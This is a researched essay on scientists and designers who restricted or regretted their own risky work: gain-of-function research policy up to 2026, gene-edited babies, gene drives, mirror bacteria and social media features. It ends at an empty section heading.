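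Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015 that these figures applied to ordinary high-containment laboratories, not his own. His staff were vaccinated against H5N1, wore respirators, worked at sealed cabinets and had to quarantine after any exposure. After accounting for each precaution, he calculated that a laboratory infection that then spread to others should happen less than once in 30 billion years.

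Fouchier had a fair point about the baseline, since an average over many laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at an unusually careful one. His own estimate is much harder to believe, because multiplying one safety factor by another works only if the precautions fail independently, and a careless or exhausted worker can defeat several at once. Respirators also don't help when a sample leaves the laboratory by mistake, as happened at the CDC. Lipsitch's side could also cite real escapes. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was so similar to viruses from the 1950s that most experts suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

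Lipsitch also made an argument that does not depend on the exact odds. He and the biologist Alison Galvani wrote that safer methods, such as studying parts of a virus or strains that cannot spread, could answer many of the same questions. If so, the benefit of a dangerous experiment is only what it adds to the safer ones. Defenders answered that parts of a virus don't always behave like the whole. That is true, but it justifies fewer experiments than they wanted to do.

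NIH commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose analysts complained that little was known about human error in laboratories. In 2016, the government's advisers concluded that only a small subset of this research needed extra oversight.

### The quiet framework of 2017

In December 2017, NIH lifted the pause. Under the new framework, a panel in the health department would review any proposal likely to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen and advise whether to fund it. The panel cleared work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories.

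Researchers and funders had thus accepted outside review in principle, but the funding institute decided which proposals to refer, and by 2021 the panel had reviewed only three. Critics had asked for risks and benefits to be weighed openly. The panel met in private and did not publish its reasons, so nobody outside the government could tell whether it was weighing them.

### COVID-19 changes the politics

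The pandemic that began in Wuhan, China, in late 2019 turned a dispute among specialists into a national one. Some people think the virus escaped from a laboratory, perhaps after scientists had altered it. Others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

The dispute affected policy because NIH had paid for coronavirus research in Wuhan. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes that year's rules to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies, which had manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. In April 2025 the Trump administration turned the government's COVID-19 website into a page arguing that the virus leaked from a laboratory. Less than three weeks later, the president issued an order against dangerous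 gain-of-function research.

The rules need not depend on where the virus came from. Laboratories can have accidents even if it came from animals, and some experiments may still be worth doing even if it came from a laboratory. In practice, the two questions have become hard to separate. On 29 July 2026, the day after the government released its latest policy, Fauci invoked his Fifth Amendment right and declined to answer dozens of questions from senators about his handling of the pandemic, according to Associated Press' *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). His silence is not evidence for either theory of the virus's origin.

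No researcher who carried out the disputed flu experiments appears to have publicly expressed regret for them. In the wider field, perhaps the closest thing to a reassessment came from Ralph Baric, an American virologist who had engineered coronaviruses. In 2021 he signed a letter in *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both theories of the virus's origin, though this was not an expression of regret for his own work. Etzel (2026), in *Pentagon asked for research projects that could have caused COVID, top scientist says*, reported that Baric had told Senator Rand Paul that DARPA, a military research agency, requested risky projects in 2018. That claim concerns who wanted such work and does not settle where the virus came from.

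The lack of public regret may be weak evidence of what these scientists privately think, because anyone who voiced doubts after 2020 could expect lawyers, reporters and congressional investigators to treat those doubts as a confession.

### Replaced a day before it began

The Biden administration released its policy in May 2024. It combined two sets of rules, covering both pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and a broader class of "dual-use" research, whose results someone could turn into a weapon. More experiments would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal.

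Both camps quite liked the policy. This was probably the closest they had come to agreement in thirteen years of argument. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus for clarity and complained mainly that the public would still learn too little about the reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had warned against impeding useful research, was largely optimistic, but thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

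The policy never took effect as planned. Universities had prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 5 May, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. It also required them to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, and to suspend such research in the United States until the new rules were ready. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts found its wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

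That vagueness soon led to a dispute within NIH. Its leaders asked the infectious disease institute to list every project that could fall under the order, but the staff listed only those they judged really dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's second-in-command, overruled them and ordered a temporary pause on the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH treated the staff's judgement as a breach of the order, though researchers who thought their work harmless presumably saw it as the expert review they wanted.

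Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some others were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. The pause therefore affected many projects unlike the experiments that had started the dispute.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, came more than ten months late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier rules had delayed such work or required a review of it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes him arguing that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue"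 and that scientists, institutions and funders must all be accountable for reporting the risks.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules;
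- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it hardier or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Without this second condition, the ban would cover much of ordinary microbiology.

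The seven outcomes are nearly the same as those listed in a US policy of March 2012, written during the bird flu dispute. That policy required a review and applied to fifteen named agents and toxins. The new policy applies to any biological agent and uses the outcomes as the basis of a ban. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from lists of pathogens to the likely consequences of the research. A list of pathogens is easier to apply but misses anything not on it, such as a newly discovered virus.

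The policy also bars federal money for life science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad. Other foreign laboratories must meet American safety standards.

### Who decides, and what happens to those who disobey

Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal involves dangerous or potentially dangerous work. If it might, they weigh its risks and benefits with a committee at their institution that includes at least five members with relevant expertise. Proposals that a funder is seriously considering then go to a single national review board of officials and outside experts.

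The board's task is to make sure a project does not fall into the banned category, if necessary by changing the experiments. It should answer within 90 days, or 30 when an emergency or national security requires it. It only makes recommendations, so the funding agency makes the final decision. But it may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose applicants declared no danger, which should discourage people from simply ticking "no".

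Researchers who find that their work has unexpectedly become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years. A researcher's breach may also count against the employer. Institutions must accept that compliance is a condition of payment, so they can be sued if they certify it falsely.

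These penalties are far harsher than any the flu researchers faced in 2012, when nobody could punish a colleague who ignored the pause. But like the gene-splicing guidelines, the policy is enforced through federal funding, which limits it in the same way. Institutions without federal funding are strongly encouraged, but not required, to set up similar oversight, and refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. Universities that take federal money must identify and report risky work funded by others, but the policy does not forbid that work. The ban also excludes purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, though a government group will monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

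### Too loose or too strict?

Lipsitch, who had asked for tighter control for more than a decade, said the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall's view had hardened since 2024, and she now thought the government intended to "put a chill" on anything to do with infectious diseases.

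Lipsitch's uncertainty is understandable. The policy calls for a ban on research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks "in any circumstance", but according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the possible benefit to medicines and vaccines against the harm. A strict board could treat almost any study of drug resistance as forbidden, while a lenient one could decide that the same study would never cause serious harm, or that the benefit to medicine outweighs the harm.

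The microbiologists' society ASM objected to the policy's breadth. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but argues that closing down these categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. This is roughly Fouchier's argument from 2015. The argument would persuade more people if the society also named some experiments that no facility could make safe enough. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. That protects a vaccine already in development better than it protects the basic research that might lead to one.

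### Waiting for the details

Much depends on guidance that agencies had yet to issue when the policy came out. They had until 18 October (90 days) to set up the national board and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to institutions. Searches up to early December found neither the board nor the guidance, although agencies may have acted without much publicity. Another passage in the policy gives them 180 days for agency-specific guidance, so some could claim to be on time until mid-January 2027.

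The projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until both the guidance and the board exist, as NIH confirmed in July. The delay therefore benefits those who want less of this research and hurts the tuberculosis laboratories, whichever side a proper review would have favored.

Extending the ban to everyone in the United States would take an act of Congress, according to the policy's first footnote. One bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board by statute to review proposed federal funding for high-risk life science. This would make the review harder for a later president to abolish, but it would still cover only federally funded research. Separate federal rules already govern who may possess certain dangerous agents, even in private laboratories. Those rules do not apply in Rotterdam, where a laboratory that took no American money would be subject only to Dutch and European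 law.

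## Can scientists give up research before it does harm?

The flu researchers defended experiments they had already finished. Other biologists have warned against things they were well placed to make before anyone had made them: babies with edited genes, genetic changes that spread through wild species, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Of these warnings, only the one about edited babies has been ignored.

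### Doudna and the meetings of 2015

In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at Berkeley, and the French microbiologist Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that scientists could use CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses, to cut DNA at a chosen spot. Doctors can use it to change some of a patient's cells, and the patient's children don't inherit that change. But if scientists edit an embryo, the child may pass the change on to later generations, so they call this heritable editing.

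In *A Crack in Creation*, her 2017 book with her former student Samuel Sternberg, Doudna described worrying about harm that gene editing had not yet done. Early in 2014 researchers in China reported the birth of gene-edited monkeys, so edited human babies no longer seemed remote. Then an entrepreneur who hoped to sell edited babies to couples tried to recruit Sternberg. Doudna had a nightmare in which Adolf Hitler asked her to explain the technique.

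She took the biologists of the 1970s as her model and invited two of them, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, to a small meeting in Napa, California, in January 2015. In *Science* that March, the group strongly discouraged anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but wanted laboratory research to continue. Edward Lanphier and several colleagues had gone further in *Nature* a week earlier, asking scientists not to edit human embryos at all. They feared, among other things, that a scandal would discredit gene editing for ordinary patients.

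In December the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that a particular use was appropriate. They did not call for a ban or a moratorium, and they did not say who would decide when a consensus existed. In 2017 a committee of the American academies loosened this position slightly, saying that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases after more research and under strict oversight.

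### He Jiankui's babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, knew these discussions well. He had attended a meeting on the ethics of gene editing that Doudna helped organise at Berkeley in January 2017. He emailed Doudna with the subject line "Babies born" in November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong.

He Jiankui edited embryos for couples in which the man had HIV, trying to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born, and a third child followed in 2019. The medical case was poor, since fertility clinics already had a simple way to keep the father's virus from infecting the child. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody knew what effects the edits would have.

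He seems to have read the 2017 report as permission, and he published his own list of ethical principles that autumn. But he had worked in secret, and a Chinese court later found that his team had forged an ethics approval, which suggests that he recognized the norm and was trying to evade it. Several American scientists had known something of his plans. Some told him privately that they disapproved, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

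In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It had to use that charge because China's rules against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty. The government added a penalty of up to seven years in prison in 2021, and in 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines prohibiting clinical research on heritable editing.

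### From a norm to a law, and to start-ups

Many other countries had restrictions before He's announcement. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. The United States blocks such trials indirectly, through a clause that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills since December 2015. The clause stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any such trial, but only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

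Scientists disagreed about whether to call for a moratorium. In March 2019 Charpentier, Berg and sixteen others called for a global one, under which each government would promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Doudna did not sign. Later that year she wrote in *Science* that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that the field needed regulation, a marked change from the plan at Napa to discourage people from heritable editing. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, said heritable editing remained unacceptable at that time. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other organisations in the field asked for a ten-year moratorium.

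Meanwhile, companies had begun to raise money for embryo editing. Preventive, an American start-up that announced almost $30 million in funding in October 2025, wants to find out whether the technique can be made safe enough to prevent inherited disease. One of its founders, Lucas Harrington, trained in Doudna's laboratory. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Preventive says it will not proceed unless the research shows the method is safe. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at countries with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates.

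The companies have a serious argument. Some couples cannot have a healthy child who is genetically theirs without embryo editing, and research done openly is safer than what He Jiankui did. But such couples are rare, because clinics can usually test embryos and choose a healthy one, so a business would probably also need customers who could have healthy children without editing.

### What Esvelt took back

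Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, realised in 2013 that scientists could use CRISPR to build a gene drive. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its young. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the young inherit it. It can spread through a wild population even if it does not benefit the animals. Researchers mainly hope to use gene drives to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria.

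Esvelt thought about misuse before he told anyone outside his group about his idea for a gene drive. He concluded that a drive would make a poor weapon because it spreads over generations, is easy to detect and could be overwritten by another drive. In July 2014, he and his colleagues published the idea and called for public discussion and regulation. They had not yet built such a drive in an animal, and most laboratories would have waited for results before publishing.

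The next spring, two biologists in San Diego who had independently arrived at the same idea reported a working drive in fruit flies. Esvelt's silence would evidently have delayed the technique by months at most. That August, members of both groups joined other researchers in asking every laboratory to use more than one barrier against escape. This was an early success and a fairly easy one, because most of the people who had to follow the advice were also giving it.

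The 2014 paper had also suggested using drives against invasive species. In November 2017 Esvelt and Neil Gemmell, a geneticist in New Zealand, wrote that this suggestion had been a mistake. New modelling suggested that a few escaped animals might be enough to spread a standard drive to most connected populations. New Zealanders want to get rid of the possums that eat their native birds, but a drive released there could reach Australia, where possums are native.

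Esvelt felt regret in the ordinary sense, though over a proposal rather than any damage. His regret was narrow, since he still thought a self-spreading drive might be right for malaria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Esvelt had argued almost from the start against using drives for profit, at least until there were proper safeguards and a record against malaria. In 2016 he asked what right anyone had to run an experiment where "if you screw up, it affects the whole world". His group now works on drives that should stay local.

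Some practices did change. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre that owns important CRISPR patents, licensed them to the seed company Monsanto on condition that Monsanto did not use them for gene drives. Members of the UN biodiversity convention rejected a moratorium on gene drives in 2018, but asked for case-by-case risk assessments and, where appropriate, the consent of affected communities. US rules for laboratory work on gene drives came in 2024, a decade after Esvelt's paper. NIH plans to include its existing guidance on gene drives in the supporting material for the policy it is now drafting.

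Nobody is known to have released a gene drive into the wild. Esvelt's change of mind is probably not the only reason, because drives for mosquitoes have also taken years to develop and governments are nervous about them. In August 2025 Burkina Faso shut down a malaria project that had released genetically modified mosquitoes, even though they carried no gene drive.

### Why the mirror-life researchers stopped

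Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins are built from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Existing life cannot evolve into one because too many parts would have to flip at once, so a mirror bacterium would exist only if people built it.

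In February 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation. They liked the idea of making mirror bacteria, which might shed light on the origin of life and produce long-lasting drugs. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared a grant to explore the technology. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) mentions other projects funded by the European Union and China.

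Bodies recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly noted this danger in 1992, but few people took it seriously when the organism seemed so far off. Nobody at the 2019 meeting was an immunologist or an infectious disease specialist.

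The warning eventually came from outside the group that wanted to build the organism. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and in 2019 it began funding Esvelt to study several of them, including mirror cells. His worry grew as he read. In February 2022 he took the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong, but Relman could not reassure him. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, and they could not reassure him either. A larger group, which included Adamala, then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity.

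Adamala told Ornes she was "embarrassed to admit" that she had not raised the risks herself. Glass began to feel ill as he went through the arguments, because they implied that his past twenty years of research could be helping to make a catastrophe possible. Both were worried about harm that had not yet happened, and somewhat dismayed at what they had overlooked.

In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first been sceptical of the danger. But they could not rule out that the bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species. They argued that laboratory safeguards would not be enough, because containment sometimes fails and others could repeat the work without the safeguards. They recommended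 that nobody create a mirror organism, even a deliberately weakened one, unless compelling evidence of safety emerged, and that funders not fund attempts. They also wanted controls on a few late steps towards creating one.

The signatories asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, some of which are promising as drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also distinguishes these molecules from mirror bacteria, and adds that chemists could probably make enough of them for medical use without the bacteria. Because this work could continue, most of the people involved could keep their laboratories running, which made it much easier to give up mirror bacteria.

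### Is a ban premature?

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that speculation about them shouldn't restrict useful early research. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubts they would be dangerous. He argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in the wild, presumably in part because much of the food there has the wrong handedness for them. Other sceptics point out that certain sugars already exist in both mirror-image forms and that immune systems can recognise both.

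The blog post *Mirror Life* borrows a broader argument from the policy writer Alexander Titus, that people have repeatedly called for bans in biotechnology over imagined disasters that never happened, while the technology went on to bring benefits. The gene-splicing scare of the 1970s fits this pattern fairly well. But the pattern is weak evidence about a new case, particularly one where the harm from a single failure could be permanent. The benefits of mirror bacteria also look much smaller than those of gene splicing.

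Ellington's point about competition is better, because it is a claim about nature that could prove true. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at using some nutrients, but reply that common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that freedom from predators might make up for the remaining disadvantage. Nobody can settle the question directly without making a mirror bacterium. Both sides favour testing how immune systems respond to harmless mirror molecules, which could narrow the uncertainty.

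Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was sceptical at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he realised that detection, which comes before antibodies, might fail. His reversal is some evidence that the risk is real, though one foundation both paid for Esvelt's early research and helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which now leads work on the risk. If the foundation's worries had steered the inquiry, the scientists with most to lose would probably have objected loudest, but several of them signed.

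Professionals who might conduct or regulate such research are less certain than the signatories. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a survey in which 27 per cent wanted to prohibit research aimed at mirror organisms now, 31 per cent opposed such a ban and 42 per cent were unsure. Yet 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

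### What institutions have done since

Scientists appear to have stopped trying to create mirror bacteria. In a statement published by Think Global Health, researchers said they knew of nobody still pursuing this, even as a long-term goal. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have said they will not fund research that would lead to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, whose international working group is drafting policy recommendations.

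Governments have done less. The American policy of July 2026 banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The article quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, as disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium. Huxiu reported that no government had banned the research by law as of September 2026.

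There is still time to pass such laws. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life could be created in ten to thirty years. But the UN advisers warned that progress on mirror molecules could make the work cheaper and simpler, so more people might attempt it.

### When one defector is enough

Giving up research early delays its dangers, and it is easier before anyone has built a career or a company on the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that mirror life should be easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were, because it doesn't exist yet and no country would gain much from it. It should also be easier to prevent than heritable genome editing. He Jiankui needed only a modest team, a standard technique and access to a fertility clinic, and couples wanted what he offered. Making a mirror bacterium would take a lot of money and several kinds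 of rare expertise, and no customers are waiting for one. A few dozen experts and funders can therefore block most of the plausible routes for now by refusing to take part.

He Jiankui's case also shows how much a norm depends on people being ready to act on it. The scientists who knew of his plans had no agreed place to report them. The strong response after the news came out may have deterred others. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but he did not go ahead after his government called the idea premature.

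Punishing He Jiankui afterwards could discourage imitators because the harm, however serious, was limited to three children and their families. Punishment after the fact would be useless against a mirror bacterium that spread, and of doubtful use against a gene drive. Rules for these technologies have to be enforced before the final experiment, which means restricting earlier steps that are not dangerous in themselves.

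Adamala would stop before making mirror ribosomes, which are reversed versions of the structures that make a cell's proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop them because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry can, and he sees a wide gap between such a tool and a living thing. Adamala's limit seems safer on present evidence, since there are other ways to make the medicines. But it would require Zhu and others to give up work they value, which the 2024 warning largely avoided doing.

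## What came of the regrets of social media's builders?

Kate Adamala and her colleagues could give up trying to make mirror bacteria because nobody had made any yet. The people who designed social media's best-known features had second thoughts only after millions of people used them every day and large companies profited from them. Most had left those companies by the time they spoke out, so they could only ask for changes.

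### The endless feed

In 2006, Aza Raskin came up with infinite scroll, which loads more content whenever a reader nears the bottom of a page. He disliked clicking through numbered pages of search results, and he showed his design to Twitter, Google and others as a more efficient interface. A Microsoft team built something similar for image search at about the same time, so the web would probably have had infinite scroll without him.

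In NPR's *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation*, Raskin says he was blind to what companies would do with infinite scroll, because "incentives eat intentions". He compares the feed to a wine glass that refills itself, so the drinker never reaches the bottom or stops to think. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he says outright that he regrets inventing it. His regret is close to agent-regret, since he meant no harm but knows that he made it.

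His most repeated phrase, "behavioural cocaine", comes from a 2018 BBC *Panorama* programme, which BGR reported on at the time. He used it again when talking to Sawant (2019). Both times he was describing app design in general, not infinite scroll in particular.

Raskin's numbers are less reliable. Shaked reports Raskin's estimate that infinite scroll wastes 200,000 human lifetimes a day. If a lifetime is 73 years, everyone on Earth would have to scroll for nearly sixteen hours a day. Masters of Scale gives half a million lifetimes a month, or about two hours a day for five billion people. That much scrolling is possible, but it is roughly all the time people spend on social media, so the estimate is right only if every minute is wasted.

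Raskin would like apps to slow down as people scroll, or to require a click to load the next page. The big platforms do neither by default, and the endless feed is still the standard design.

### The Like button

Facebook released the Like button in February 2009. *The Creators of Some of Technology's Most Addictive Features* (Morris, 2017) summarises an October 2017 *Guardian* article by Paul Lewis in which two of the people behind the button, Justin Rosenstein and Leah Pearlman, voiced their misgivings. Rosenstein called Likes "bright dings of pseudo-pleasure" and said that people with good intentions often build things that have bad side effects. Pearlman told Lewis that she had installed software to hide her own news feed. When Vice asked Rosenstein for the most insidious form of manipulation, in *The Secret Ways Social Media Is Built for Addiction*, he chose the push notification rather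 than Likes.

Instagram, which Facebook owns, began hiding Like counts in a Canadian trial in 2019 and later extended it to other countries. Internal documents leaked in 2021 show employees telling Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, that they "didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". The documents also show that executives expected parents and the press to welcome the change anyway. In May 2021 Instagram and Facebook gave users the option to hide the counts.

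The trial hid Like counts from other people, but users could still look up the count on their own posts, which is presumably the one an anxious teenager checks. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that Like counts are harmless than it appears to be.

### The retweet button

Chris Wetherell led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009. Until then, people had to copy a message and paste it into a new one, which gave them a moment to think. He told BuzzFeed News in July 2019 that "we might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon" (*How the Retweet Ruined the Internet*). Later articles tend to leave out that he thought removing the button everywhere would be a mistake, and that he preferred to suspend retweeting for audiences that regularly amplified abuse. He thought that without the button, people would pay users with large followings to spread their messages.

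He became alarmed in 2014 as he watched Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. The technologist Andy Baio collected 316,669 Gamergate tweets over 72 hours and found that about 69 per cent were retweets. This shows that the harassers used the retweet button heavily, but without a figure for ordinary topics, it is unclear how much worse the button made the harassment.

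In the same article, David Rand, who studies misinformation at MIT, suggested stopping people from retweeting articles they had not opened. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, wondered whether adding a comment might make people think first. Twitter tried a version of each idea in 2020.

- **A prompt to read first.** From June, some Android users who were about to retweet an unopened article saw a message asking if they wanted to read it. Twitter reported that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the prompt, and that opening an article before retweeting it rose by 33 per cent. It said little about the trial's size or design.
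- **A comment box.** In October, shortly before the US election, Twitter began showing everyone who tapped "retweet" a box for adding a comment. Overall sharing fell by 20 per cent. But 45 per cent of the resulting comments were single words of agreement, and 70 per cent had fewer than 25 characters.

Twitter kept the prompt and extended it to more users, but dropped the comment box in December because it had not produced more thoughtful posts. The box had slowed sharing considerably, which addressed Wetherell's complaint, but a company that sells advertising has little reason to count slower sharing as a success. In 2022, Twitter's researchers published a better-designed test, a randomised experiment on abusive replies. People who saw a prompt asking them to reconsider went on to post 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than people who did not.

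WhatsApp, another Facebook company, set the firmest limit on sharing. After false rumours on the service contributed to a series of mob killings in India in 2018, it limited users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It later said that forwarding had dropped by a quarter worldwide. WhatsApp acted because of the killings and pressure from the Indian government, and no repentant designer seems to have been involved.

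### "We did it anyway"

Two former Facebook executives came closer to guilty regret. Sean Parker, the company's first president, told an Axios event in November 2017 that Facebook's designers had set out to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. They did this by giving users "a little dopamine hit" whenever someone liked or commented on a post. He said the inventors "understood this consciously. And we did it anyway." But according to Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, he doubted that he had understood the consequences when he was recruiting early users. He admitted to knowingly exploiting a human weakness, but not to foreseeing the harm.

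Chamath Palihapitiya, who had run user growth at Facebook, went further that month at Stanford's business school, saying that he felt "tremendous guilt" and that he and his colleagues "kind of knew something bad could happen". Fortune (2017) linked his guilt to Russian interference in the 2016 election, although he had said in the talk that the problem was global and not about Russian adverts. After Facebook replied that he had left more than six years earlier, he wrote that Facebook was "a force for good in the world", according to Business Insider's *Former Facebook exec*.

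Around this time, Facebook changed its feed to show fewer viral videos, which it said cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per user. In January 2018 it also began favouring posts that friends were likely to comment on and share. In the leaked documents, its own staff warned that the new formula rewarded outrage, so a change meant to make time on Facebook more worthwhile may have made public argument worse.

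### From a slide deck to the courtroom

In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a product manager at Google, circulated a presentation asking colleagues to respect people's attention. Google gave him a job thinking about ethics, and he left about three years later without having changed its products, according to Shaked. Fortune (2016) complained that his 2016 essay on how technology "hijacks" minds drew less notice than it deserved. In 2018 he and Raskin helped found the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group.

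That year Apple, Google, Facebook and Instagram all introduced tools for tracking and limiting screen time. The tools matched what Harris had asked for, and Zuckerberg had borrowed Harris's slogan, "time well spent", so Harris's campaign probably had some influence. But the tools seem to have done little. TikTok's internal documents, made public through a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024, show that prompting teenagers after 60 minutes of use reduced their average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107. Stronger tools can do more. In an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, people who could set their own daily limits on apps cut their use by about 16 per cent.

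Harris also took his case to British MPs. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), he said that feeds work like slot machines because users never know what the next pull will bring. He argued that companies, not users, should be responsible for how compelling feeds are. The Center for Humane Technology's *What We Do* lists 42 lawsuits by state attorneys general among the group's successes.

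Harris and Raskin popularised the idea that the platforms' design is the problem, through testimony and the 2020 Netflix film *The Social Dilemma*, but the legal argument came largely from bereaved families. US law shields platforms from most suits over what their users post. The parents of young men who died in a car crash while using Snapchat's speed filter sued over the filter itself, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let their case proceed.

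The evidence came mainly from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who copied thousands of internal pages and gave them to regulators and *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021. The pages included the Like-count results and research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen had not invented any of the disputed features, so she had no invention to apologise for. About two months after the first stories, a group of attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram. In October 2023, 41 states and the District of Columbia filed lawsuits, according to Issue One's *Over 40 state attorneys general bring lawsuit saying social media is addictive*.

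*The Movement to Protect Kids from Addictive Technologies* (Bernstein, 2025) describes a movement that gained strength after the pandemic and combined parents' activism with lawsuits by families, school districts and attorneys general. The states would probably have sued even without the repentant designers, but they would have had a much weaker case without Haugen's documents.

### The trials of 2026

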